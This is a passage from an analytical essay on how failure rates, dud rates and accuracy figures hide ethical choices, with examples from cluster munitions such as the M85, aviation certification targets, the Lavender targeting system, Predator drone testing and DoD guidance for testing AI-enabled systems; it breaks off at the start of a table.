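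### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, provided the strongest case for a treaty based on failure rates. Governments widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet available. According to Norwegian People's Aid, producers' test results showing failure rates as low as 1 per cent persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy it. In 2004 Norway declared a national failure-rate limit of 1 per cent in any climate or terrain.

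After the 2006 war, the organisation worked with a bomb-disposal expert and Norway's defence research establishment to find out how the M85 had performed in Lebanon. Israel had not released data on how many shells it fired or where, so the team examined individual strike sites. Trained searchers cleared the surface and subsurface at several of them, and the team found enough evidence at three sites to calculate a failure rate.

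| Source of the figure | Dud rate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | 0.06% | Only duds that were armed |
| British commanders' assumption, Iraq 2003 | 0.74% | All duds |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 1.11% | 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets |
| The same tests, highest propellant charge | 1.47% | All duds |
| Impression of one bomb-disposal expert, Iraq 2003 | 4–8% | Two to four duds per shell of 49 bomblets |
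| Three strike sites, Lebanon 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5%, 12.2% | Duds from shells that opened normally |

The failure rates at the three sites were roughly ten times the advertised rate. King and colleagues acknowledge that the sites were not a random sample. Clearance teams only reported places where they had found unexploded bomblets, so strikes that left none would be missing. But for the true average to be 1 per cent, there would have to be about nine equally large strikes with no duds for every strike like these. The team also excluded duds from shells that failed to open properly, although a child can pick up one of those as easily as any other. This removed 43 duds from the count at one site.

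Several test conditions favoured the weapon. Norway fired at flat, hard gravel, which is ideal for a fuze that works on impact. Only 35 bomblets needed their self-destruct mechanism, and nine of those mechanisms failed. Without any self-destruct mechanism, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11, so the trial provided little evidence about the feature that was supposed to solve the problem. The Norwegian guns also had shorter barrels than some of those in Israel, Britain and Germany. Longer barrels allow a larger propellant charge, which makes the shell spin faster and damages more bomblets.

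Ground conditions do not explain the results in Lebanon very well, because most of the ground there was hard and lightly vegetated too. The soldiers were professionals under relatively little stress, and their ammunition was fairly new. Searchers found fuzes crushed during ejection from the shell, parts apparently broken by excessive spin, and bomblets that had hit each other or been hit by fragments from a nearby explosion. About half of the duds from normally opened shells were armed, which means that both the main fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed. The study does not show how much each cause contributed, but it predicts worse results with old shells, badly trained troops and soft ground.

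One of the larger trials of its kind could not establish whether the M85's dud rate was above or below the 1 per cent limit, even on gravel. It recorded 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.3 per cent if each bomblet counts as an independent trial.

The manufacturer's figure of 0.06 per cent is a "hazardous dud rate", which leaves out duds that never armed. If a test of 5,000 bomblets leaves 350 duds, of which 35 are armed, the failure rate is 7 per cent but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 per cent, which would pass a 1 per cent limit. In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, the manufacturer compared its 0.06 per cent with rates of 20 to 40 per cent for American bomblets, although the American figures counted all duds.

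Norwegian scientists tested whether unarmed M85 duds were harmless by putting 93 of them in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling or transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 did. The decision to treat unarmed duds as not hazardous was both an engineering mistake and a judgement about which dangers to civilians count.

### Self-destructing mines

In one case, international law explicitly adopts a failure rate. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby-traps, requires antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, usually a battery that runs down. With both features, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

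If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be intact after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. The backup has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000. Those 990 are supposed to be disabled, but a farmer can't tell which ones they are, and a deminer has to treat each one as live.

The protocol states the acceptable risk explicitly, as aviation's numerical safety targets do. It sets two rates and two deadlines, so a government that thinks ten live mines are too many knows which clause to amend. But the requirement applies to how makers design and build the mines, so an army can comply and still leave more live mines than the figures allow. The protocol also doesn't cover the first 30 days, when a mine that kills a civilian doesn't count as a failure.

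The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits all antipersonnel mines, including self-destructing ones. The United States belongs to the protocol but not to the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rolled back restrictions on US use of antipersonnel mines in December 2025. The protocol's rates have mattered more since then, because they still bind the United States when its own policy changes.

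### American cluster munitions since 2025

The United States is buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth at least $210 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new artillery shell called the XM1208. The Intercept first reported the deal in February 2026. Each shell releases nine bomblets, each of which bursts in the air and throws out 1,200 pieces of tungsten. The design has several fuzes and a self-destruct feature to keep the dud rate below 1 per cent.

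When The Intercept asked about the shell's failure rate, an Army spokesperson said the shell had passed all required testing and complied with the Pentagon's cluster munition policy. Since 2017, a new weapon with "advanced features" can comply even if its failure rate exceeds 1 per cent, so the answer does not show that the shell meets that limit. The munitions analyst N.R. Jenzen-Jones said there was no public data on how often the shell fails in the field. In March, Jacobs and Houlahan (2026) and three other members of Congress asked Hegseth for the dud rate and the test conditions used to measure it.

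The XM1208's small number of bomblets is an improvement, perhaps a bigger one than its promised dud rate. An M85 shell carries 49 bomblets, so at a 10 per cent dud rate it leaves about five duds. An XM1208 carries nine and would leave about one at the same rate. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Army wants the capacity to make at least 30,000 XM1208 shells a year in the United States. Those 30,000 shells would contain 270,000 bomblets, and firing them all would leave 2,700 duds at a 1 per cent dud rate or 27,000 at 10 per cent.

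Nine bomblets is also the most that the Convention's exemption allows. The shell would still not qualify, because the exemption requires each submunition to detect and engage a single target, and the Army wants the shell for "imprecisely located enemies within an area".

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) observes that this contradicts US policy, which still divides the weapons into reliable and unreliable ones. If the weapons are inherently indiscriminate, a lower dud rate cannot change that. The last confirmed US use was in Yemen in 2009. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that researchers for the Coalition's 2026 monitor knew of allegations that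 Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran that year, but could not verify them.

### Hitting the target and choosing it

Accuracy figures raise a similar problem for weapons that explode as they should. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that claims of accuracy for automated targeting conflate a weapon's relation to its designated target with that target's relation to the facts or rules that make it legitimate. Suchman writes that no improvement in hitting designated targets can address the growing uncertainty about whether those targets are legitimate.

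Suchman takes the idea of questioning accuracy from Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a sociological history of nuclear missile guidance. The usual measure for such missiles is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. MacKenzie showed how much organisation and judgement that figure required. American crews test-fired missiles westward from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would fly north over the Arctic. To trust the published accuracy, people had to agree that the test flights were good evidence about wartime flights, a difficulty that Norway's gravel also raised on a much smaller scale.

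MacKenzie studied whether missiles would reach fixed installations, such as silos, whose identity was not in doubt. Suchman's cases come from American counterterrorism, where an analyst has to decide from video, phone records and patterns of behaviour whether somebody is an enemy. In 2010, US forces in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killed 23 unarmed civilians after drone crews, analysts and ground troops misidentified them as a threat, an error that more accurate bomb guidance would not have corrected.

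Suchman presents the conflation as a premise of her critique, and it is easier to find in public claims about precision than in military procedure. Armed forces call establishing what a target is before attacking it "positive identification", and the crews in Uruzgan were trying to do this. A defender of automation could also reply that projects like Maven, the Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone video, are attempts to improve identification. This reply works for recognising a truck but is weaker for deciding whether a man is a combatant, because the software needs examples that people have already labelled, and those people may disagree about who counts as a combatant.

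### An invented campaign of 1,000 strikes

Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes. The weapon hits the designated object in 985 and misses in 15. Investigators later find that 60 of the 985 objects had been wrongly designated. In one case, analysts had labelled a family's van as a munitions truck.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often did the weapon hit what its users designated? | 985 ÷ 1,000 | 98.5% |
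| How often did it hit a correctly designated object? | (985 − 60) ÷ 1,000 | 92.5% |

A reliability report would give the weapon's reliability as 98.5 per cent, with 15 failures. It would count the 60 strikes on wrongly designated objects as successes, because the weapon's required function is to hit the designated object. In total, 75 strikes did not hit a correctly designated object, five times the number of reported failures.

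Better guidance would barely change the second figure. If the weapon never missed, and the analysts were wrong about the last 15 objects as often as about the rest, the air force would hit about 939 correctly designated objects and 61 wrongly designated ones, one more wrongful strike than before. To reduce the 60 wrongful strikes substantially, the air force would have to change how it chooses targets, which the weapon's reliability report gives nobody a reason to examine.

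The 92.5 per cent also depends on a rule for what counts as a correct designation. If the air force classes every vehicle of the enemy's interior ministry as military, then designating an ambulance with the ministry's badge as a military vehicle counts as correct. Anyone who disputes that rule would calculate a third figure, and no investigation of the strikes would settle which figure is right.

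### Lavender and the 90 per cent figure

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a program called Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said that someone had measured how accurately it designated people as militants.

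About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to examine why the program had picked a name. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

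The Israeli military denied this account in a statement to *The Guardian*, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and in its own directives. The 90 per cent figure comes from the officers' anonymous testimony.

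If the testimony is accurate, the sample of 300 people was large enough for its purpose, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 87 to 93 per cent. The problems were what the figure measured and how commanders used it. It measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries, and affiliation alone does not make somebody a lawful target. The result also applied only to the list that the staff had sampled. One officer said that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. The army would have needed to check the 90 per cent figure again each time it changed the threshold.

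An error rate of one in ten across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Whoever approved the lists accepted errors on roughly that scale. One officer explained that in war there is no time to examine every target, so you accept the margin of error and live with it. People can dispute that reason, including by asking whether human analysts would have done better. But this is a clear case of a hidden ethical question, since the public learned of the error rate and the reason for accepting it only because officers talked to a reporter.

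The officers also said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Commanders are supposed to judge proportionality for each attack, but a standing allowance settles that question for thousands of attacks before anyone knows who is in the house.

### What published rates are good for

The M85 study is also the best evidence in favour of using failure rates. It refuted a manufacturer's claimed failure rate by measuring the rate in the field. If the manufacturer had only called the M85 "safe", counting duds in an olive grove could not have proved it wrong. Norway and Austria suspended the use of their own M85 stocks in 2007, and according to Norwegian People's Aid the study informed the treaty negotiations the following year. This history fits Porter's argument that numbers let outsiders challenge officials.

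Failure rates also allow comparison. The Israeli M85 failed about 10 per cent of the time at the sites in Lebanon, while the clearance authorities there considered 25 per cent realistic for all the bomblets together, most of them older American types. The M85 was much better, though the study could not determine how much of the difference came from its self-destruct mechanism. A government that intends to use cluster munitions anyway ought to know this, and a campaigner who says that all of them are equally bad ignores information that could save lives.

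Refuting a claim about a weapon's reliability requires less evidence than justifying the weapon. Evidence from three sites was enough to show that "under 1 per cent" was false for those strikes. To justify the M85 by its dud rate, a government would have needed results for mud, snow, old shells and frightened gun crews, and a reason to accept the remaining duds. King and colleagues therefore used a failure rate throughout their study but still advised against basing the treaty on one. They also cite a Human Rights Watch finding that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. If so, the figure may have added to the harm.

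Outsiders would find it harder to check an accuracy figure than a failure rate. Deminers can count the duds left in the ground without access to military files. A crater shows where a bomb landed, but not why someone aimed it there. To check target designations as the M85 study checked duds, investigators would have to establish who the dead were, and the military would have to disclose who it had thought they were.

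## Airworthiness and the acceptable rate of death

Aviation regulators publish the highest probability they will accept for a failure that kills people. On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that could kill two or more people should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Military drone rules use the same method, although a drone has nobody aboard to protect and may carry missiles meant to kill people.

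### How a design earns its certificate

A manufacturer and the authority first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that a new design has to meet. Engineers then carry out a functional hazard assessment. They work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned, and assign every "failure condition" to a severity class. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has five classes.

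| Class | Effect on people | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the pilots | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

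For the worst failure conditions, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Two computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, if their failures are independent. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

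Complex software rarely has a meaningful failure rate, and nobody can test all its possible states. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a set of procedures for writing and checking requirements and code that become stricter as the possible consequences get worse. If the evidence satisfies the authority, it issues a type certificate for the design. Monitoring continues after certification. For example, mechanics have to inspect backup systems at set intervals because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. Armed forces mostly certify their own aircraft, using similar methods.

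The table contains moral choices. It permits a failure that kills one passenger to happen a hundred times as often as one that kills two. Someone who counted only expected deaths would permit it twice as often. The factor of 100 is easier to defend when the more severe failure destroys an airliner with 200 people aboard, which is what the catastrophic class usually means.

Much also depends on the severity class the manufacturer chooses. Boeing's engineers classed an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software as "major" in normal flight, because they assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so the software could rely on one sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress responded with a 2020 law, and FAA guidance now emphasises clear documentation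 of failure modes and pilot response times. This gives outsiders a better chance of finding assumptions like Boeing's, which had been hidden in a hazard assessment.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces the limit for catastrophic failures to British regulators who certified Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They derived the limit in five steps.

| Step | Result per flight hour | Kind of step |
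| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how often severe accidents happen | 1 in 1 million | Rough estimate |
| Attribute 10 per cent of them to the aircraft's systems | 1 in 10 million | Rough estimate |
| Decide that Concorde's systems should do better than this | Less than 1 in 10 million | Value choice |
| Assume that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions | No change | Convention |
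| Give each condition an equal share of the total | 1 in 1 billion | Convention |

The calculation is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The regulators divided by 100 because adding up every hazard on the aircraft had proved impractical. They assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily", according to the European version of this guidance as restated by Sassofia (2024), a training company.

Regulators had to judge how many deaths were acceptable, because accident records show only how many people die. They used the existing rate as their benchmark. This had some justification, since passengers who had read about plane crashes kept buying tickets. However, someone who thought the airlines of the 1960s killed too many people would have had good reason to demand a lower rate.

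The conventions affect the result as much as the value choice does. If an aircraft has 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, and each occurs at exactly the maximum permitted rate, its systems alone will cause one severe accident per million flight hours, which was the regulators' pre-Concorde estimate for severe accidents from all causes.

The expected number of catastrophes also grows with the fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. Over that time, a single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times, which fits the FAA's description of such failures as not anticipated during the life of the whole fleet. But 100 conditions at the limit would together be expected to cause six catastrophes.

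In practice, many failure conditions will fall well below their limits, and the FAA warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. A calculated figure is not enough for approval if experience indicates that the failure can happen. But a result up to three times the limit may still comply, because the calculations are uncertain.

The FAA's account is a good example of an absorbed question because readers can find out who chose the figure, why they chose it, and which of the assumptions were rough. When the same "10⁻⁹" appears without explanation in a contractor's requirements, the question is hidden again. The figure also applies to aircraft very unlike Concorde. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators use it for catastrophic failures in the more demanding of their two categories for electric air taxis, which carry only a few people.

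### When nobody is aboard

A drone that crashes in an empty desert kills nobody, so its owner can treat the loss as an expense. In 1998, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described the Predator surveillance drone as "attritable" in *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million. The Air Force later bought seven or eight spare Predators a year to replace losses. Losing aircraft without losing pilots is in itself a moral gain. *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Combat, 1991-2003* (Haulman, 2003), an Air Force history, lists eliminating risk to pilots among the advantages of drones, alongside saving money.

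The Pentagon's 2003 reliability study of drones showed how many losses the services had tolerated. It counted serious mishaps, roughly those that destroyed an aircraft, killed someone or did at least $1 million of damage.

| Drone | Serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
| --- | --- |
| Predator | 32 |
| Hunter | 55 |
| Pioneer | 334 |

Bone and Bolkcom (2003) told Congress in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that the accident rate for drones was 100 times that for crewed aircraft. Studies differed on the causes. The journalist Charlotte Adams (2005) reports that the Pentagon's study attributed 17 per cent of drone mishaps to human error, while an Air Force study of 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 found human factors in 60 per cent.

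The services had a financial reason to make drones more reliable. Peck's *Pentagon unhappy about drone aircraft reliability* describes complaints that crashes were raising costs and leaving fewer drones available. General Hal Hornburg, who ran the Air Force's combat command, rejected the idea that drones were simply expendable. According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2010), the Predator's loss rate fell within a few years from 30 per 100,000 hours to about that of single-engine private aircraft.

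NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing military drones, STANAG 4671, redefines "catastrophic" to protect people on the ground rather than the aircraft. An uncontrolled crash that could kill somebody is catastrophic, while a forced landing that destroys the drone but probably kills nobody belongs in a less severe class. For drones under 150 kilograms, a companion standard sets a lower permitted rate of catastrophic failure as weight increases, from one in 10,000 flight hours for a 15-kilogram drone to one in 100,000 for a 150-kilogram one.

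Civil regulators start from the number of deaths. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote the risk assessment that European operators use for many of the riskier civil drone flights. Its target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The expected number of deaths per hour is roughly

crashes per hour × people per square kilometre × area hit × chance that a person in that area dies.

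Suppose a drone crashes once every 3,000 hours, about as often as the Predator had serious mishaps by 2003, and each crash kills everyone within an area of 1,000 square metres. Over a desert with one inhabitant per square kilometre, it would kill an average of one person every three million flight hours, which meets the target of no more than one death per million hours. Over a town with 3,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, it would kill an average of one person every 1,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the target rate.

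A limit per flight hour does not show how the risk is distributed, even though it makes sense to judge the drone by where it flies. A drone that just meets the limit and circles one village for 5,000 hours a year has about a 0.5 per cent chance of killing a villager each year. If it flew the same hours across a continent, the risk to each person would be negligible, but the regulator's figure would be the same. The figure also does not account for whether the villagers agreed to the flights or benefit from them.

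### The Predator's tests and its missiles

In October 2000, the Air Force's test centre tried out the Predator at a base in Nevada. The Air Force had approved requirements in 1997 for a surveillance aircraft that had to watch a target area 75 per cent of the time, from up to 400 nautical miles away. The trials also covered strike support, search and rescue, and directing mortar fire.

The results were poor. According to DOT&E's *FY 2001 Annual Report* (2002), the data suggested that the Predator could manage 60 per cent, and only with a confusing handover procedure that the Air Force banned soon afterwards. Bad weather grounded it three times. Its target location errors were about twice the required limit. The aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, but its missions were supposed to last at least 20. A commander also barred flights with its de-icing wings during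 the trials because the flight profile was unsafe.

The test office concluded that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". The Air Force's test centre had seen the same limitations but called it effective, though "not without limitations and difficulties". The two bodies disagreed about how much the limitations mattered to the missions in the requirements. Operators were more positive still. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002), an Air Force general responds to the report by saying that the drone is "working well with us". DOT&E explained that units in the field used it only for tasks and in weather that it could handle.

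While these arguments continued, the Air Force was arming the drone. It fired 16 Hellfire anti-tank missiles from Predators at old tanks. Twelve were direct hits, three landed just behind the tank and one missed by miles. The true hit rate under those conditions could have been from about 48 to 93 per cent. The Air Force told the test office that the work was "experimental only" and gave it neither the results nor a plan for buying armed Predators. By the end of 2001, the CIA was using them over Afghanistan. The Air Force later changed the drone's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, which *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* attributes to its new multi-role capability.

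The evaluation tested whether the Predator could watch a place, send back useful pictures and keep flying. It tested these things well, and the testers resisted pressure to approve a popular aircraft. But the requirements were for a surveillance aircraft, and the office had no data on the armed version. The evaluation was not designed to assess how well a crew could tell a fighter from a civilian through the drone's camera, or to decide who should answer for a mistake.

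Officials did conduct at least one other review. According to a transcript hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a Pentagon official said at an October 2001 briefing that before the missile demonstration, the government had checked whether the armed Predator complied with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The government concluded that the drone was not a prohibited missile.

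An airworthiness authority would not have filled the gap. When its engineers assess an armed drone, they check whether the missile stays attached in turbulence, whether it separates cleanly and whether its exhaust damages the wing. Their job ends once the missile is safely away, so a drone that has just killed a family by mistake can still be fully airworthy. This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody else examines the strike, but officials should not offer an airworthiness certificate as evidence that anyone has.

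### Downer on figures that nobody can test

No manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that shorter tests and calculations can't establish a failure rate of one per billion flight hours. Engineers have to judge whether a test resembles real flight, whether two faults are independent and whether they have thought of every way the aircraft could fail. Those judgements may be expert, but no calculation can show that they are correct to one part in a billion.

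Downer accepts that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe. He attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly, airlines flying similar aircraft for many millions of hours, and investigators learning from the crashes. Regulators can therefore trust a new airliner largely because it resembles older ones. Putting a new kind of machine through the same calculations does not justify the same trust in it.

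The aviation industry's best reply is its safety record. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it believes service experience shows that the resulting level of safety remains acceptable. It has also never relied on the numbers alone, since it bans designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. This is a good defence of airliners, but it does little to justify an autonomous weapon whose software changes every few weeks, because the safety record resulted from slow change, investigation and calculation together, and nobody can tell how much the calculations contributed.

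Drones have the advantage that their owners can learn from crashes without a crew dying, and the fall in the Predator's loss rate suggests that they did. But while a crash leaves wreckage and a missing aircraft, a strike on the wrong person may leave nothing that the drone's owner is obliged to investigate.

### The Nimrod safety case

Experience can also make people careless. In September 2006 a British Nimrod, a four-engined surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for the British government. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been present for decades.

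A few years earlier, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that was supposed to find dangers of this kind in the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because they had settled the conclusion in advance, their work became a paperwork exercise.

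The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers had modified the aircraft several times and first fitted it with in-flight refuelling equipment in 1982, during the Falklands War. Part of the record therefore came from an aircraft with a different design, a problem one would expect given Downer's emphasis on design stability.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them short enough for the people who run the aircraft to read and use. He also named people he held responsible, and Britain set up a new Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Assurance cases can still be useful. The written argument gave Haddon-Cave something to check, and any careful reader could have seen its gaps, but nobody with enough independence read it carefully until after the crash.

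### European and American guidance on AI

Machine learning makes certification harder because engineers train the software on examples and cannot trace each behaviour to a written requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a continuing mismatch between this experimental way of working and aviation's fixed stages and documents. Its survey of the field finds ordinary verification and validation insufficient where failures would be most serious.

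The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the broader approach. In its second AI roadmap, from 2023, EASA treats AI as a tool to support people and stresses human oversight, according to *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025). It set out detailed objectives for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that applicants must provide evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the conditions they designed the system for, which becomes very difficult when those conditions vary in many ways at once.

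The concept paper also calls for an ethics-based assessment. Applicants have to consider unfair bias, personal data, environmental effects and whether the system could manipulate its users or erode their skills. It is a safety problem if pilots forget how to land because the software always does it. But an airline that uses AI to monitor its crews may be doing wrong even if every flight arrives safely, and people can raise that objection through EASA's assessment.

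The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) focuses much more narrowly on safety. It covers how to make AI safe and how to use AI to make flying safer. Its guiding principles do not include an ethics assessment, though one does bear on responsibility. The FAA wants people to avoid personifying AI, because treating a system like a human crew member can obscure the duties of those who design and operate it. A safety regulator can reasonably argue that it has neither the mandate nor the expertise to judge fairness or surveillance, but this means an applicant can satisfy the roadmap without anyone considering either issue.

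The two approaches may converge on the engineering. European and American standards bodies are jointly writing ED-324, a process standard for certifying aviation products that contain AI, and opened a draft for comment in 2025. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November of that year. The applications are still often modest. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), which cites both the draft standard and the concept paper, concerns software that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight.

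Both regulators write mainly for civil aviation, and neither's guidance covers the strike. EASA's ethics questions concern people who use the system or whose data it handles. The guidance might help an engineer show that the truck-hunting drone's navigation software works, but it contains no questions about the people in the trucks.

### Licensing an autonomous system in stages

A single certificate suits a finished design better than software that keeps changing. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) proposes "evidence-based licensure", under which an authority would license a system only within the limits where testing has shown it to be dependable. The authority could extend the licence as evidence accumulated, and would sometimes license a particular combination of people and machine, much as a driving licence covers a person for cars but not for motorcycles.

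This would require a different kind of testing. If a ground robot hits a tree, testers need to know whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, planned a bad path or chose to hit it to avoid something worse. Tate wants instruments that record this internal reasoning, so that the authority can check whether the system behaves well for the right reasons. That would be difficult for software whose developers may not understand its decisions. Tate also wants to remove the boundaries between developmental, operational and later testing, which would give testers more evidence but could make it harder to keep them independent of the developers.

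Staged licences have an ethical advantage over a single failure rate because each one must state what the system may do and where. A licence for the drone could permit attacks on empty vehicles in open desert and forbid attacks on people. The authority would still need a reason for drawing the line there, and a commander in a hurry would press for an extension, but a change of purpose would at least require a decision. The Air Force added missiles to the Predator as an experiment outside its evaluation. Under staged licensing, it would have needed a new licence first.

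## Test coverage and the limits of what testing can show

Tate's staged licences would widen a drone's permissions as evidence accumulated, so they depend on how much evidence a test programme can produce. The Department of Defense's current guidance on testing is in three documents. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures that operational testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems must follow. For the developmental testing that comes earlier, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on AI components, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on whole machines.

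The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the procedures for testing them are immature. The AI guidebook lists automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning, so the manual may not cover some of the weapons that are hardest to test.

### From requirements to retesting

Testers start from the requirements, which for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", according to the autonomy guidebook. Its example is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without bumping into anything. Engineers who know little about autonomy may require the arm to grasp the tool and also to avoid contact with objects, even though the tool is an object. They may instead forbid contact with a list of named objects, which cannot include everything the arm might encounter. Or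 they may delete the behaviour from the requirements as untestable. Engineers working on the truck-hunting drone could easily delete "do not attack anyone who is surrendering" for the same reason, without anybody deciding that surrendering soldiers don't matter.

Developers then train the software to score well on some measure. The AI guidebook warns that standard measures almost never suit a mission exactly. In its example, a chemical-attack alarm may go off so often that troops can't use it if the contractor's incentives reward only detecting attacks. The drone's developers face a similar choice between two kinds of error. Suppose they test two versions of its software on 100 enemy trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles.

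| Result | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy trucks correctly marked as targets | 95 | 80 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly marked as targets | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy (correct answers ÷ 1,100) | 99.2% | 98.1% |

Version A is more accurate, but it would attack four times as many civilian vehicles. The guidebook's standard for weighing such errors is "commanders' actual operational preferences". That is better than relying on whichever measure a programmer happens to use, but the people in the civilian vehicles get only as much weight as the commander gives them.

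The next job is to choose test scenarios and data. The manual requires test data that the developers never see, since software can do well on pictures it has already learned from. The data must represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples.

The autonomy guidebook recommends alternating between simulation, which allows many more tests, and live trials, which are more realistic. Testers can run thousands of simulated flights to look for problems, then fly a few real ones to check the simulator's accuracy. They can randomly vary the simulated weather, light and sensor noise, but only within ranges someone has set. Simulators often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare, and adversaries hide how they plan to fight.

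The guidebook also describes STPA, a hazard analysis that comes from Leveson's work on accidents. Analysts list the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, then work back to the control decisions that could cause them. A team tried this on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

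A runtime monitor can check the main software during flight and override it, for example by sending the drone home when it strays outside its area. Some monitors hand control to a less capable but more dependable program when the main software receives input unlike its training data. If a drone carries a validated monitor, the autonomy guidebook lets certifiers accept weaker evidence about the main software. This is reasonable for rules the monitor can check, such as a boundary on a map. But if the main software misses a person's raised hands, a monitor that relies on the same camera may miss them too.

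The manual requires criteria for retesting a fielded system when the system or its surroundings change. It also notes that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models.

### Trust, judgement and ethics as measurements

Several passages in these documents turn a human or moral matter into something that testers can record.

| Matter | Wording | What testers record |
| --- | --- | --- |
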